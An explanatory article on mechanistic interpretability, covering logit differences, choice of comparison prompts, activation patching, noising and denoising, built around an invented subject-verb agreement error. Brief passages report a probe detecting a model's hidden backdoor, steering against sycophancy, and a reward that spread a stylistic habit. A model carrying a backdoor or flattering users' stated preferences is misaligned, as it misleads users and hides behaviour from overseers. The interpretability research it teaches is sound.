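# Finding the Cause of One Surprising Next-Token Prediction in a Transformer

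## What counts as the cause of one surprising prediction?

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The likely tokens are usually ones a reader would have guessed, but sometimes the model puts a singular verb after a plural subject or repeats a number that the text has just corrected. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its output, offers ways to investigate such cases, because anyone who has the model's weights can record and change any intermediate number. But "what caused this token?" can mean several things, and a method for answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

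### From tokens to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that served for much of the early work, there are 50,257 possible tokens, each vector has 1,600 entries, and 48 layers of computation follow. The vector at each token position is the start of that position's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions:

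$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Attn is a set of parallel attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vector from every position up to and including its own. It converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted average of the value vectors at those positions to the stream. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that takes the vector at each position separately, expands it, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original size. MLPs often handle factual recall.

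After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits, one score $z$ per token. A function called softmax makes them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

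$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = e^{\,z_a - z_b}$$

The logit difference $z_a - z_b$ is therefore the log odds between the two tokens, which is why *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses it to measure the model's confidence in one name over another.

The example used from here on has invented numbers. After "The keys to the cabinet", the grammatical verb is "are", because the subject is "keys". Suppose that a model instead gives "is" a higher score, with a logit difference ("is" minus "are") of +0.8. The odds are then $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2 to 1, in favor of the wrong verb. After "The keys to the cabinets", the logit difference is −2.4, so the odds of "is" are about 1 to 11 and the model favors the correct verb. The model's pass on the first prompt is the anomalous run, and its pass on the second, edited prompt (the counterfactual prompt) is the comparison run. The correct token, "are",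 is the foil. The gap to explain is the increase of 3.2 in the logit difference, from −2.4 to +0.8, which multiplies the odds of "is" by about 25.

None of these figures gives the probability of "is" itself. The odds are 2.2 to 1 whether the model assigns 44% to "is" and 20% to "are" or only 4.4% and 2%, with the remainder going to words such as "in" or "were".

It is still useful to measure in logits, because the logit difference splits into a sum with one direct contribution from each head and each MLP. This works because the final residual stream is the sum of the layers' outputs, and the logit difference is a linear function of that stream, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vector. Probabilities do not split this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability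 by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The measure has a weakness, which they also describe. It rises when the surprising token's score rises, but also when only the foil's score falls. In the example, an intervention on the comparison run that broke the model and left "is" and "are" with equal scores would move the difference from −2.4 to 0, closing three quarters of the gap without explaining anything about the error. They therefore advise looking at the two tokens' scores separately as well.

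### Surprising compared with what?

A prediction is anomalous when the model gives high probability to a next token that is unexpected by some stated reference. The reference may be the correct answer, a human reader's expectations, or the model's own behaviour on similar prompts, and these can disagree. "The keys to the cabinet is" breaks a rule of grammar and differs from what the model predicts when "cabinet" is replaced with "cabinets". It is much less odd compared with what people actually write, since hurried writers make the same mistake. This is some reason to expect a model trained to predict human text to give a wrong word a fair probability.

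A prediction can also be surprising by word frequency but plainly right in context. In a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which one sentence begins "when people say plasma" and the phrase later recurs, cut off before "plasma". GPT-2 correctly ranked "plasma" first, although the word is rare. Whether this prediction needs a special explanation depends on the reference used to judge it.

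Philosophers have long observed that "why P?" tends to be short for "why P rather than Q?", and the answer changes with Q, so the foil Q needs stating as well. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Elmo drank water because he was thirsty, which explains why he drank but not why he chose water over tea. For the cabinet prompt, "why 'is' rather than 'are'?" is a question about singular and plural. Changing the foil to "were" mixes in tense, and changing it to "in" makes the question about why a verb came next at all. All three questions are reasonable, but there is no reason to expect the same parts of the model to explain each answer.

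### Text, components and training

A person may want to know which words in the context triggered the token. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, showed how much a foil helps answer this. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A standard gradient method, which scores each input word by how strongly the output responds to small changes in it, usually gives most weight to the word just before the prediction. That word explains the "-ing" but little else. When they asked why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" got the most weight, and when they replaced "crying" with "walking", "stop" did. They then tested the approach on pairs of sentences in which a grammatical rule determines which word should matter. Some pairs included a distracting noun much like "cabinet", such as "lights" in "A sketch of lights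 doesn't appear". In GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, the contrastive scores matched the rule better overall than the ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) goes further and divides the logit difference itself among the words of the context.

Such scores warrant some caution. Barez and colleagues cite findings that gradient maps can highlight inputs to which the model is insensitive, and that different attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same input. In the cabinet example, the edit gives firmer evidence because adding one "s" flips the verb, but it doesn't show how a singular noun that is not the subject came to affect the verb.

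That is a question about which components carried the effect to the output, whether heads, MLPs or features (directions in the activations that respond to a recognisable property of the text). The architecture narrows the possibilities. If each word is one token, "cabinet" is at the final position, where the model makes its prediction, so the residual stream there contains its grammatical number from the start. Any information about "keys" at that position must have come through an attention head. The error might therefore lie in a head that moved too little information from "keys", in an MLP that gave too much weight to "cabinet", or somewhere else.

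An answer is a circuit, a set of components and connections said to carry out the behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish between two approaches to finding circuits, looking for the parts that reproduce a general ability, such as comparing numbers, across a whole dataset of prompts, and tracing the computation behind the output for a single input. A surprising prediction calls for the second approach, at least at first, because a circuit fitted to average behaviour may describe what the model does when it gets the verb right.

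To explain why the model has such a mechanism, one has to look beyond the words and components to its training. Some tools search the training text for passages that match an output word for word. Others, called influence functions, estimate how the output would change if one training example had been given slightly more weight. Their original form works poorly in practice because it assumes, among other things, that training ended exactly at an optimum. Later versions drop that assumption.

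OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) gives a historical explanation of this kind. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often. The reference here was the usage of earlier models, since a goblin in a metaphor is not an error. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The first useful clue came from the context. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which put instructions to use playful language before the conversation. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest.

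OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, in which scores for a model's outputs adjust its behaviour. It compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with creature words. During training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and described a loop in which outputs with the habit become further training data. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins.

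This is good circumstantial evidence. The decisive test would be a second training run, identical except for the missing reward, but OpenAI doesn't report one. It also didn't locate any head, layer or feature that makes "goblin" likely, though it hardly needed to in order to fix the problem. It retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training too early to benefit from these changes, so OpenAI told its coding tool Codex to avoid creatures unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. That instruction changes the model's prompt but doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

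### Reading a layer and changing it

Someone who does want the components has two kinds of tool, and they give different kinds of evidence. The first kind reads what a layer represents. The simplest is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*. It takes the residual stream at some middle layer and applies the unembedding to it, as though the model had stopped there:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U\, h_\ell$$

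The result is a ranked list of tokens for each layer. In a sentence about a model with 175 billion parameters, GPT-2's middle layers ranked "million" first after "175" and the final layer ranked a comma first, so "billion" never ranked first. In the plasma text, the correct token ranked first only in the very last layers. For the cabinet prompt, the lens would show the layer where "is" overtakes "are", which would hint at where to look.

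A logit lens reading is a hint with known defects. The lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the output does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the lens's readings are biased towards certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, but because it is trained to match the model's final output, it can hide the intermediate steps that a researcher hoped to see.

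A newer refinement, the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), measures how a small change in a layer's activations would shift the model's present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. It recovers meaningful words from layers where the logit lens gives gibberish, although its results for roughly the first third of the model are still noisy. Because of the averaging, the lens shows what an activation tends to make the model output across many contexts, which may differ from what it did in this one.

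Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of the text from the activations, belong to the same family, as does noting which features are active. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. Knowing that the information is present is enough for some jobs. Barez and colleagues describe a simple probe that detected when a model's hidden backdoor was active, with near-perfect separation, but did not explain how the backdoor worked.

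Suppose a probe on the cabinet prompt finds "plural subject" at the final position, in a middle layer. The reading may be accurate even though the model still prefers "is". The later layers may never have used the information, or they may have used it but something stronger outweighed it. More probing can't distinguish these explanations, so a researcher has to change the value, run the rest of the model and see what happens to the logit difference. Activation patching does this with a value copied from another run. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, includes this requirement in the definition of a circuit: whoever proposes one should say what will happen when a part is removed or replaced.

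The same vector can be used both to read an activation and to intervene on it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens to read how strongly an activation points towards each of two words, which suggests whether the activation represents them. It then swaps the two amounts and lets the model continue, to test whether those representations affect the output.

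A change in the output is evidence that the altered value had an effect in that run. No change is weaker evidence that it had none, since the model may have a second copy of the information or reach the same result another way. The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributed, including any information that the text is English or that the next word is a verb. Replacing it with the head's output from the "cabinets" run changes only what depends on that one "s".

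## Which comparison prompt isolates the cause?

Activation patching copies a value from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. If a component has the same value in both runs, the copy changes nothing, however much that component contributes to the surprising token. The choice of second prompt therefore limits which causes patching can find, because it determines which values differ between the runs.

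### What an edit can expose

"The keys to the cabinet" has two nouns that might affect the verb, and changing either one gives a comparison prompt. Changing "keys" gives "The key to the cabinet", where "is" is correct. Suppose the logit difference after this prompt is +3.0 (again an invented number).

| Prompt | "is" minus "are" | Change from the anomalous run |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | +0.8 | – |
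| The keys to the cabinets | −2.4 | −3.2 |
| The key to the cabinet | +3.0 | +2.2 |

Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" shows how the nearby noun pushes the prediction towards "is", but it reveals very little about "keys". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every activation before the edited word, including those at "keys", is identical in the two runs, and patching any of them has exactly zero effect.

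Changing "keys" to "key" raises the difference by 2.2, so the plural subject was working against the error, but not strongly enough to prevent it. Patching between these two runs traces how the subject's grammatical number reached the last position. A researcher who suspects that some head moved too little of that information needs this pair of prompts.

Even together, the two comparisons miss any cause that contributes equally to all three runs. Suppose one MLP adds 1.2 to the score of "is" on every prompt of this kind because "is" is the more common word. Neither comparison would reveal this, but without the MLP's contribution the model would have preferred "are" (0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4), so the MLP is as much a cause of the mistake as "cabinet" is. The two nouns may also interact. If their effects added up, "The key to the cabinets" would score −0.2. A very different score would mean that one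 noun's effect depends on the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people, but not those that detect that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country. Studying other parts of the computation requires a different pair. For "The Colosseum is in", replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds components that respond to the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian finds those that respond to the language.

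*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows that the choice of edit can change which attention heads patching detects. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model correctly completes with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced a circuit for this task, including three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, patching detected only one of the three heads. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones, almost every variant of the method detected all three. They argue that the first edit traces which of the two names is the answer, while the second traces the names themselves. They recommend trying several edits when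 the prompt allows it.

### Finding the edit

A five-word prompt has few words that could be the cause, but with several hundred sentences, the researcher has to search first. A simple way is to delete half the text and check whether the surprising token still gets a high score. If it does, the search continues in the remaining half, and if it doesn't, something in the deleted half mattered. Repeated halving narrows 256 sentences to one in eight steps if a single sentence is responsible. If either of two sentences is enough to produce the high score, deleting only one won't remove it, so it is worth trying combinations of deletions when no single deletion works.

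This search finds text that promotes the surprising token. It would never lead to "keys", because making the subject singular makes "is" more likely. Edits that make the surprising token more likely are therefore also worth recording, because they point to text that was suppressing it.

The next step is to shrink the edit from a sentence to a word, and then to one property of that word, such as its grammatical number, until any smaller edit would leave the anomaly in place. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow edits like this for exploring because they help identify what each component tracks. For testing a finished circuit, they recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit supposedly uses.

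Deletion is useful for searching but makes a poor final pair, because it shifts all the text that follows. Patching copies a value from a position in one run to the same position in the other, so the two prompts should have the same number of tokens, with the edit in the same place. If the tokenizer splits "cabinets" into "cabinet" and "s", the last position in one prompt has no counterpart in the other. The easiest fix is to use another noun, such as "door" and "doors", and check that the model still makes the mistake. CircuitKIT, a software library described in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), discards pairs of unequal length by default but can instead pad the edited prompt with neutral tokens.

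The foil, the token to compare with the surprising one, should be a token that the comparison prompt makes likely. Examples are the right digit for an arithmetic error, or the corrected number when the model repeated the old one. A sudden switch from English into another language has no single foil, because many English words could have come next. In that case, a researcher can average over several foils or choose a metric that doesn't need one.

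Last, the researcher should repeat the whole experiment with other edits. Some should test the same idea in different words ("drawer" and "drawers"), since the circuit they find can change with the wording. Some should test a different idea, as "key" does. Others should be harmless, to show how much any change affects the model.

### Swapping a word or adding noise

A researcher can damage the first prompt instead of writing a second one, usually by adding Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the initial vectors, or embeddings, of the words that matter. This avoids having to align two prompts or find a suitable replacement word. Meng and colleagues used this method on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, to argue that recalling a fact depends mainly on MLPs in the early-middle layers.

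Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token swaps on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. The effect of restoring the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was barely noticeable with swaps and was two to five times lower across different settings.

The sentences about John and Mary suggested a reason. On intact prompts, the name mover heads gave an average of 58% of their attention to the correct name. After a swap, they did the same with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally control the name movers, which recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. Apparently, besides removing the identity of one word, the noise had put the model in a state unlike anything in its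 training, where parts of the mechanism no longer worked normally.

They didn't conclude that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swaps gave the sharper peak. The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. All these tests used models of at most 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, but the argument against noise doesn't depend on size. It is especially strong for surprising predictions, because a noised prompt has no correct answer to serve as the foil and may produce oddities of its own.

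### Logit difference, probability or KL divergence

The metric can change the result as much as the edit can. Using the same token swaps on factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that MLPs at the subject's last token had 4.3 times the effect of MLPs at its middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.2 times the effect when measured in logit difference.

Probability can also hide an effect when the token starts out unlikely, as a surprising token usually does in the comparison run, because probability can't fall below zero. The logit difference has no such limit. Suppose "is" has a probability of 2% after "The keys to the cabinets", and a researcher copies in a head's output from the anomalous run. Even if that output pushes strongly against "is", the probability can fall by only 2 percentage points, which may look like noise.

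Zhang and Nanda found a real case in GPT-2 small, which has two heads that work against the correct name. The correct name had an average probability of 3% in the edited prompts, and patching measured in probability missed one of the heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the average dropped to 0.05%, and patching with this metric missed both heads. The logit difference still detected them.

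The logit difference, for its part, ignores every token except the chosen two. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ in the run that the patch should reproduce, and $Q(t)$ is its probability in the patched run. The sum is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, which makes it useful when there is no obvious foil. It also guards against an error that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, in which a circuit appears complete because it includes half of the components that help and none of those that hinder. However, the sum also picks up changes unrelated to the question, and because it is never negative, it can't show whether a patch favored the surprising token.

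For a wrong verb or a wrong number, the logit difference is the natural first choice, along with the two separate scores. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since this takes almost no extra compute once the model has run. When the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

### Harmless edits as a baseline

A model may change its answer after an edit for reasons unrelated to the edit's purpose. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 919 medical exam questions about patients. The answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they switched the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they merely paraphrased one sentence. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, but without the paraphrases for comparison, the first would have looked like gender bias.

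They say the problem arises because one can edit a variable such as gender only by changing words, which also changes sentence rhythm, token frequencies and other features the model responds to. They therefore propose comparing each targeted edit with paraphrases that change about the same share of the tokens. The share matters because, on two of three questions about how to treat a patient, the model's answer changed more than twice as often when paraphrases altered 60% of the tokens as when they altered 5%.

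Applying this baseline to an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice gave a significant effect in only 5 of 120 tests. All five involved adding colorful language to prompts for the smaller of two Llama models. Comparing the effects with the randomness of the model's own sampling would have been too lenient. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 failed the comparison with paraphrases.

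Some effects do pass the test. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed the answer in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, far above the baseline. The test also detected a small gender bias in how Qwen models guess a person's occupation from a biography. Failing the test is only weak evidence that an effect is absent, because the medical datasets were small and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which raises the baseline an effect must exceed.

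Yang and colleagues studied answers, but their check is easy to apply to internal components too. In the cabinet example, one could change "to" to "for", or "cabinet" to "cupboard", and record the logit difference each time. The shift of 3.2 stands out if a dozen such edits move the difference by only a few tenths. But if some of them move it by 3, the flip from "is" to "are" may show only that the two logits were close and easily changed. Similarly, a head that has as large an effect between "cabinet" and "cupboard" as between "cabinet" and "cabinets" is probably not tracking grammatical number.

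### How far the choice changes the circuit

Recent evidence on this question is mixed. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for features that are active together more often on prompts showing some behaviour than on a contrasting set. The method then adds or subtracts the corresponding directions while the model runs, to strengthen or suppress the behaviour. One test on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, varied only the contrasting set.

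For toxic language, almost any contrast worked. The method reduced toxicity by 0.167 with the original contrast set and by 0.118 with unrelated web text, even though the two circuits shared only 7% of their connections. The choice of contrast mattered more for sycophancy, here the tendency to choose the answer that a user has said they prefer. The sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions, and the effect fell from 0.070 to zero when the contrast was ordinary web or encyclopedia text. Such text has no answer options, so the comparison can't separate features for agreeing with the user from features for answering multiple-choice questions.

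Matching the format wasn't always enough either. Drawing new contrast prompts from the same source cut the effect on sycophancy to 0.014, below the 0.02 that Saadatinia and colleagues treat as the limit of noise, although random reshuffles of the original data preserved the effect. The method selects features that occur together, without patching, so these figures don't apply directly to patching. But patching has the same problem, because any unintended difference between two prompts becomes part of what the comparison measures.

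*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), by Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, gives a more reassuring result for a model of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and some stretches occur twice. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy and let ESM-3, a model trained to fill such gaps, predict it from the other copy. For the comparison, they spoiled the other copy by replacing its amino acids with similar ones, replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones, shuffling them, or masking them all. Spoiling an unrelated stretch at the same distance on the other side of the hidden amino acid hurt the predictions much less, which confirmed that the model was using the repeat.

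The four edits gave circuits of different sizes. Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuit, and the other circuits contained most of it. Circuits found with one edit also performed comparably when tested with another. Of the neurons found with similar amino acids, 83% were also found with shuffling. The figure was lower, 73.5%, for neurons linked to biological concepts. Some of those concepts come from the same similarity table that the researchers used to choose the replacements.

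The two studies are compatible with each other and with the results on John and Mary. All four protein edits removed the same information, the content of the second copy, by different means. The edits to the names removed different information, as edits to "cabinets" and "key" do, and the mismatched sycophancy contrasts introduced an unwanted difference. Agreement among several edits is therefore good evidence that a circuit doesn't depend on one particular replacement, but it can't reveal a cause that none of the edits changed.

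### A worked case: the irrelevant number

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) took most of these precautions when they built the comparison prompts for *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They studied anchoring, the tendency of people and language models to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Each of their 100 questions had a numerical answer. One question, whose correct answer was 27 days, followed a sentence about a slot machine that mentioned either 15 (the low anchor) or 49 (the high anchor).

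The model had to choose among nine values by giving a letter, so every answer was a single token. Each anchored prompt had a control prompt with the same slot-machine sentence, but with a string of X's in place of the number. The string had as many tokens as the number, so everything after it had the same position in both prompts. Since models can favor certain letters, the researchers asked each question with the options in four different orders, which gave 400 pairs for each kind of anchor.

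The surprising token here is the letter of the anchor value, and the foil is the letter of the correct answer. The table gives the average rise in the logit difference (anchor minus correct) from the control prompt to the anchored one. The "Instruct" models have had further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Rise, low anchor | Rise, high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.28 | 2.29 |
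| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.69 | 7.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.78 | 1.41 |

A rise of 7.10 in the logit difference multiplies the odds of the anchor value by about 1,200, and a rise of 0.12 increases them by 13%. Owusu and colleagues then checked whether this measure reflected anchoring in general by comparing it with the shift in the model's average estimate over all nine options. For high anchors, the rank correlation was 0.75 in the Llama base model but only 0.18 in its Instruct version. A circuit for the logit difference in the Instruct model may therefore explain little of how its estimates move.

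To find the circuit, they estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the logit difference. They then kept the highest-ranked connections at their values from the control run and gave everything else its value from the anchored run. The circuit's faithfulness is the fraction of the gap between the two runs that this recovered. Averaged over circuits of all sizes, faithfulness was between 0.92 and 0.97 for their best method and between 0.25 and 0.33 for random connections. Ranking whole components instead of connections gave at most 0.71. But the average gives most of the weight to large circuits. With only the top 5% of connections, faithfulness for low anchors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.41.

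About two thirds of the top connections were the same for low and high anchors, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor worked nearly as well for the other when averaged over all sizes. This could mean that the model has a single pathway for anchoring, but some of the shared connections may respond to any number at all, because both comparisons use control prompts with X's in place of the number. Comparing the prompt containing 15 directly with the one containing 49 would cancel out the effect of having a number and leave only the effect of its value.

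The multiple-choice format itself affects the behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of the questions when given nine options, but on 2% when given two. The circuits are also averages over many questions, so someone explaining one anchored answer should patch that question and its own control.

### When there is no natural counterfactual

Some anomalies have no obvious, closely matched comparison prompt. For example, a glitch token is a vocabulary entry that rarely appeared in training and can trigger output unrelated to the prompt. Replacing it with an ordinary word changes the meaning, the spelling and the token's training frequency at once. With swaps alone, the best option is to try many different ordinary words and look for components that matter regardless of which one is used.

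In other cases software can write the missing prompt. CircuitKIT can replace a name with another of the same type, replace a word with another of the same part of speech, or reverse who did what to whom, all of which should change the answer. It can also paraphrase a prompt or insert an irrelevant sentence, which should not change the answer. These last two edits are useless for finding a circuit, because the two runs have almost no difference to explain, but they can serve as the harmless baseline. An inserted sentence changes the prompt's length, so the library's filter would remove such a pair before any comparison by position.

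Seth and colleagues' library checks, among other things, that the two prompts in a synthetic pair have the same length, that the answer is a single token, that the logit difference between the prompts is large enough to study, and that the model usually gives the right answer. For an anomaly, the last requirement should instead be that the model reliably prefers the surprising token on one prompt and the foil on the other.

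Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of texts, so it doesn't need a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this slightly more principled than replacing the output with zero. The choice of texts determines what information is removed, as the choice of comparison prompt otherwise would. An average over random web pages removes nearly everything specific to the sentence. An average over many sentences of the form "The keys to the …", half ending in a singular noun and half in a plural one, preserves the sentence pattern and the plural subject and mainly removes the number of the last noun. But an average may be a value that no real text produces, so it can disturb the model somewhat as noise does.

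Two of CircuitKIT's methods also work without pairs. IBCircuit learns which components it can suppress without harming the model's performance, and CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network. Seth and colleagues tested them on the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified 15 important heads. Three gradient methods that use pairs recovered 9 or 10 of these heads among their top 15 components, while IBCircuit recovered 5 and CD-T none. The lack of pairs can't fully explain the lower counts, because a fourth method that used pairs recovered only 2. CD-T's circuit also reproduced the behaviour well, using mostly MLPs. But without a contrast, it is harder to tell which aspect of the behaviour such a circuit explains.

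In a long transcript, an edit near the beginning might have changed everything the model wrote afterwards. Replacing one passage with neutral text of the same length keeps the positions aligned, although the later text may then refer to something that is no longer there. Another option, which researchers have used to study hallucinations, is to run the same prompt several times and compare a transcript that contains the anomaly with one that doesn't. The transcripts will differ because models usually choose each token partly at random. Up to the first difference, the text and all the activations are identical, so there is nothing to patch. If the first difference is the surprising token itself, the model computed the same probabilities both times and only the random draw differed. The comparison is informative only when the transcripts diverge earlier, at a word that made the later anomaly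 more likely.

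## Which tokens, heads and routes carried the prediction?

With a pair of prompts and a metric in hand, a researcher can use activation patching to find which internal values account for the difference between the two runs. The basic experiment changes one value at a time:

1. Run the model on both prompts, saving every internal value and the two logit differences.
2. Pick one value, such as the output of one attention head at one position.
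3. Run the model on the anomalous prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen value, overwrite it with the one from the comparison run, then let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference and divide the change by the gap between the two original runs.
5. Repeat for the next value, starting again from the untouched anomalous run.

Writing LD for the logit difference, the score from step 4 is

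$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{anomalous}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{anomalous}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{comparison}}}$$

In the cabinet example, suppose one head, H1, outputs something different at the final position after "cabinet" than after "cabinets". Copying its "cabinets" output into the "cabinet" run moves the logit difference from +0.8 to −0.8. That is a change of 1.6 out of 3.2, so H1 has an effect of 50%. This patch alone makes the model prefer "are".

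A patch that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that closes the whole gap scores 100%. Zhao points out that scores can fall outside this range, because a patch may overshoot the comparison run or push the model in the opposite direction. If patching another head raised the difference from +0.8 to +1.12, that head would score −10%, meaning its original output had been reducing the error. The scores of separate heads may not add up to 100%, since one head's effect may depend on another's or duplicate it.

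### Noising and denoising

The experiment above used noising, which puts values from the comparison run into the anomalous run to test whether the surprising prediction depends on the original values. Denoising puts values from the anomalous run into the comparison run to test whether they are enough to produce the surprising token there.

Noising and denoising can give different answers about the same component, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small circuits. In the first, component C switches on only if A and B are both on. Noising either A or B switches C off, so noising finds all three components. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B still has its comparison value, so denoising finds only C. In the second circuit, C switches on if either A or B is on. Denoising now finds all three, while noising finds only C, because noising A or B alone leaves the other to keep C on.

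The cabinet error could work like the first circuit, occurring only when H1 signals a singular noun nearby and another head attends too little to "keys". In that case, correcting either head would prevent the error, but copying H1's output into the "cabinets" run would not cause it.

A successful denoising experiment can also hide a component's dependence on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's value brings back the answer, because the value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". That value is enough to produce "Prize" given the rest of the model, but the neuron still needs the head's output to compute it.

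*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) gives a real case of denoising. The prompts contained patterns of three arbitrary tokens in which the third repeated either the first or the second. After ten examples, Gemma 2-2B completed the next pattern correctly 99% of the time. Without examples, it repeated the first token in only 1% of cases. Wessel then copied the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads from a run with ten examples into a run with none. Accuracy on the "repeat the first" rule rose to 56%, whereas copying the outputs of random heads left it below 1%.

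The prompt without examples was the same for both rules, but the model repeated the first or the second token depending on which run had supplied the values, so the copied values must have carried the rule. Nine of the 16 heads retrieve the answer token at a late stage. Copying only those nine gave 18%, so their outputs alone were not enough to explain the rise.

Noising is the natural first step for a surprising prediction because it tests the run in which the surprise occurred. It is also the default in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score outputs during reinforcement learning. Denoising then shows whether the components found by noising can produce the surprise in another context.

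### When the information reaches the last position

Testing every component at every position would take many runs, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces. The largest useful piece is the whole residual stream at one position after one layer. Patching it at each position and layer shows which positions hold the relevant information after each layer.

The cabinet prompt is too short to show this, because the edited word is at the last position. The prompt "The keys to the cabinet usually" adds an adverb, so the model predicts the verb from the position of "usually", and any information about "cabinet" has to get there through an attention head.

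Before the first layer, patching the residual stream at "cabinet" closes the entire gap, because that token is the only difference between the prompts, while patching at "usually" does nothing. After the last layer, the reverse is true. In between, the effect at "cabinet" falls and the effect at "usually" rises, and the layers where this happens contain the heads that moved the information.

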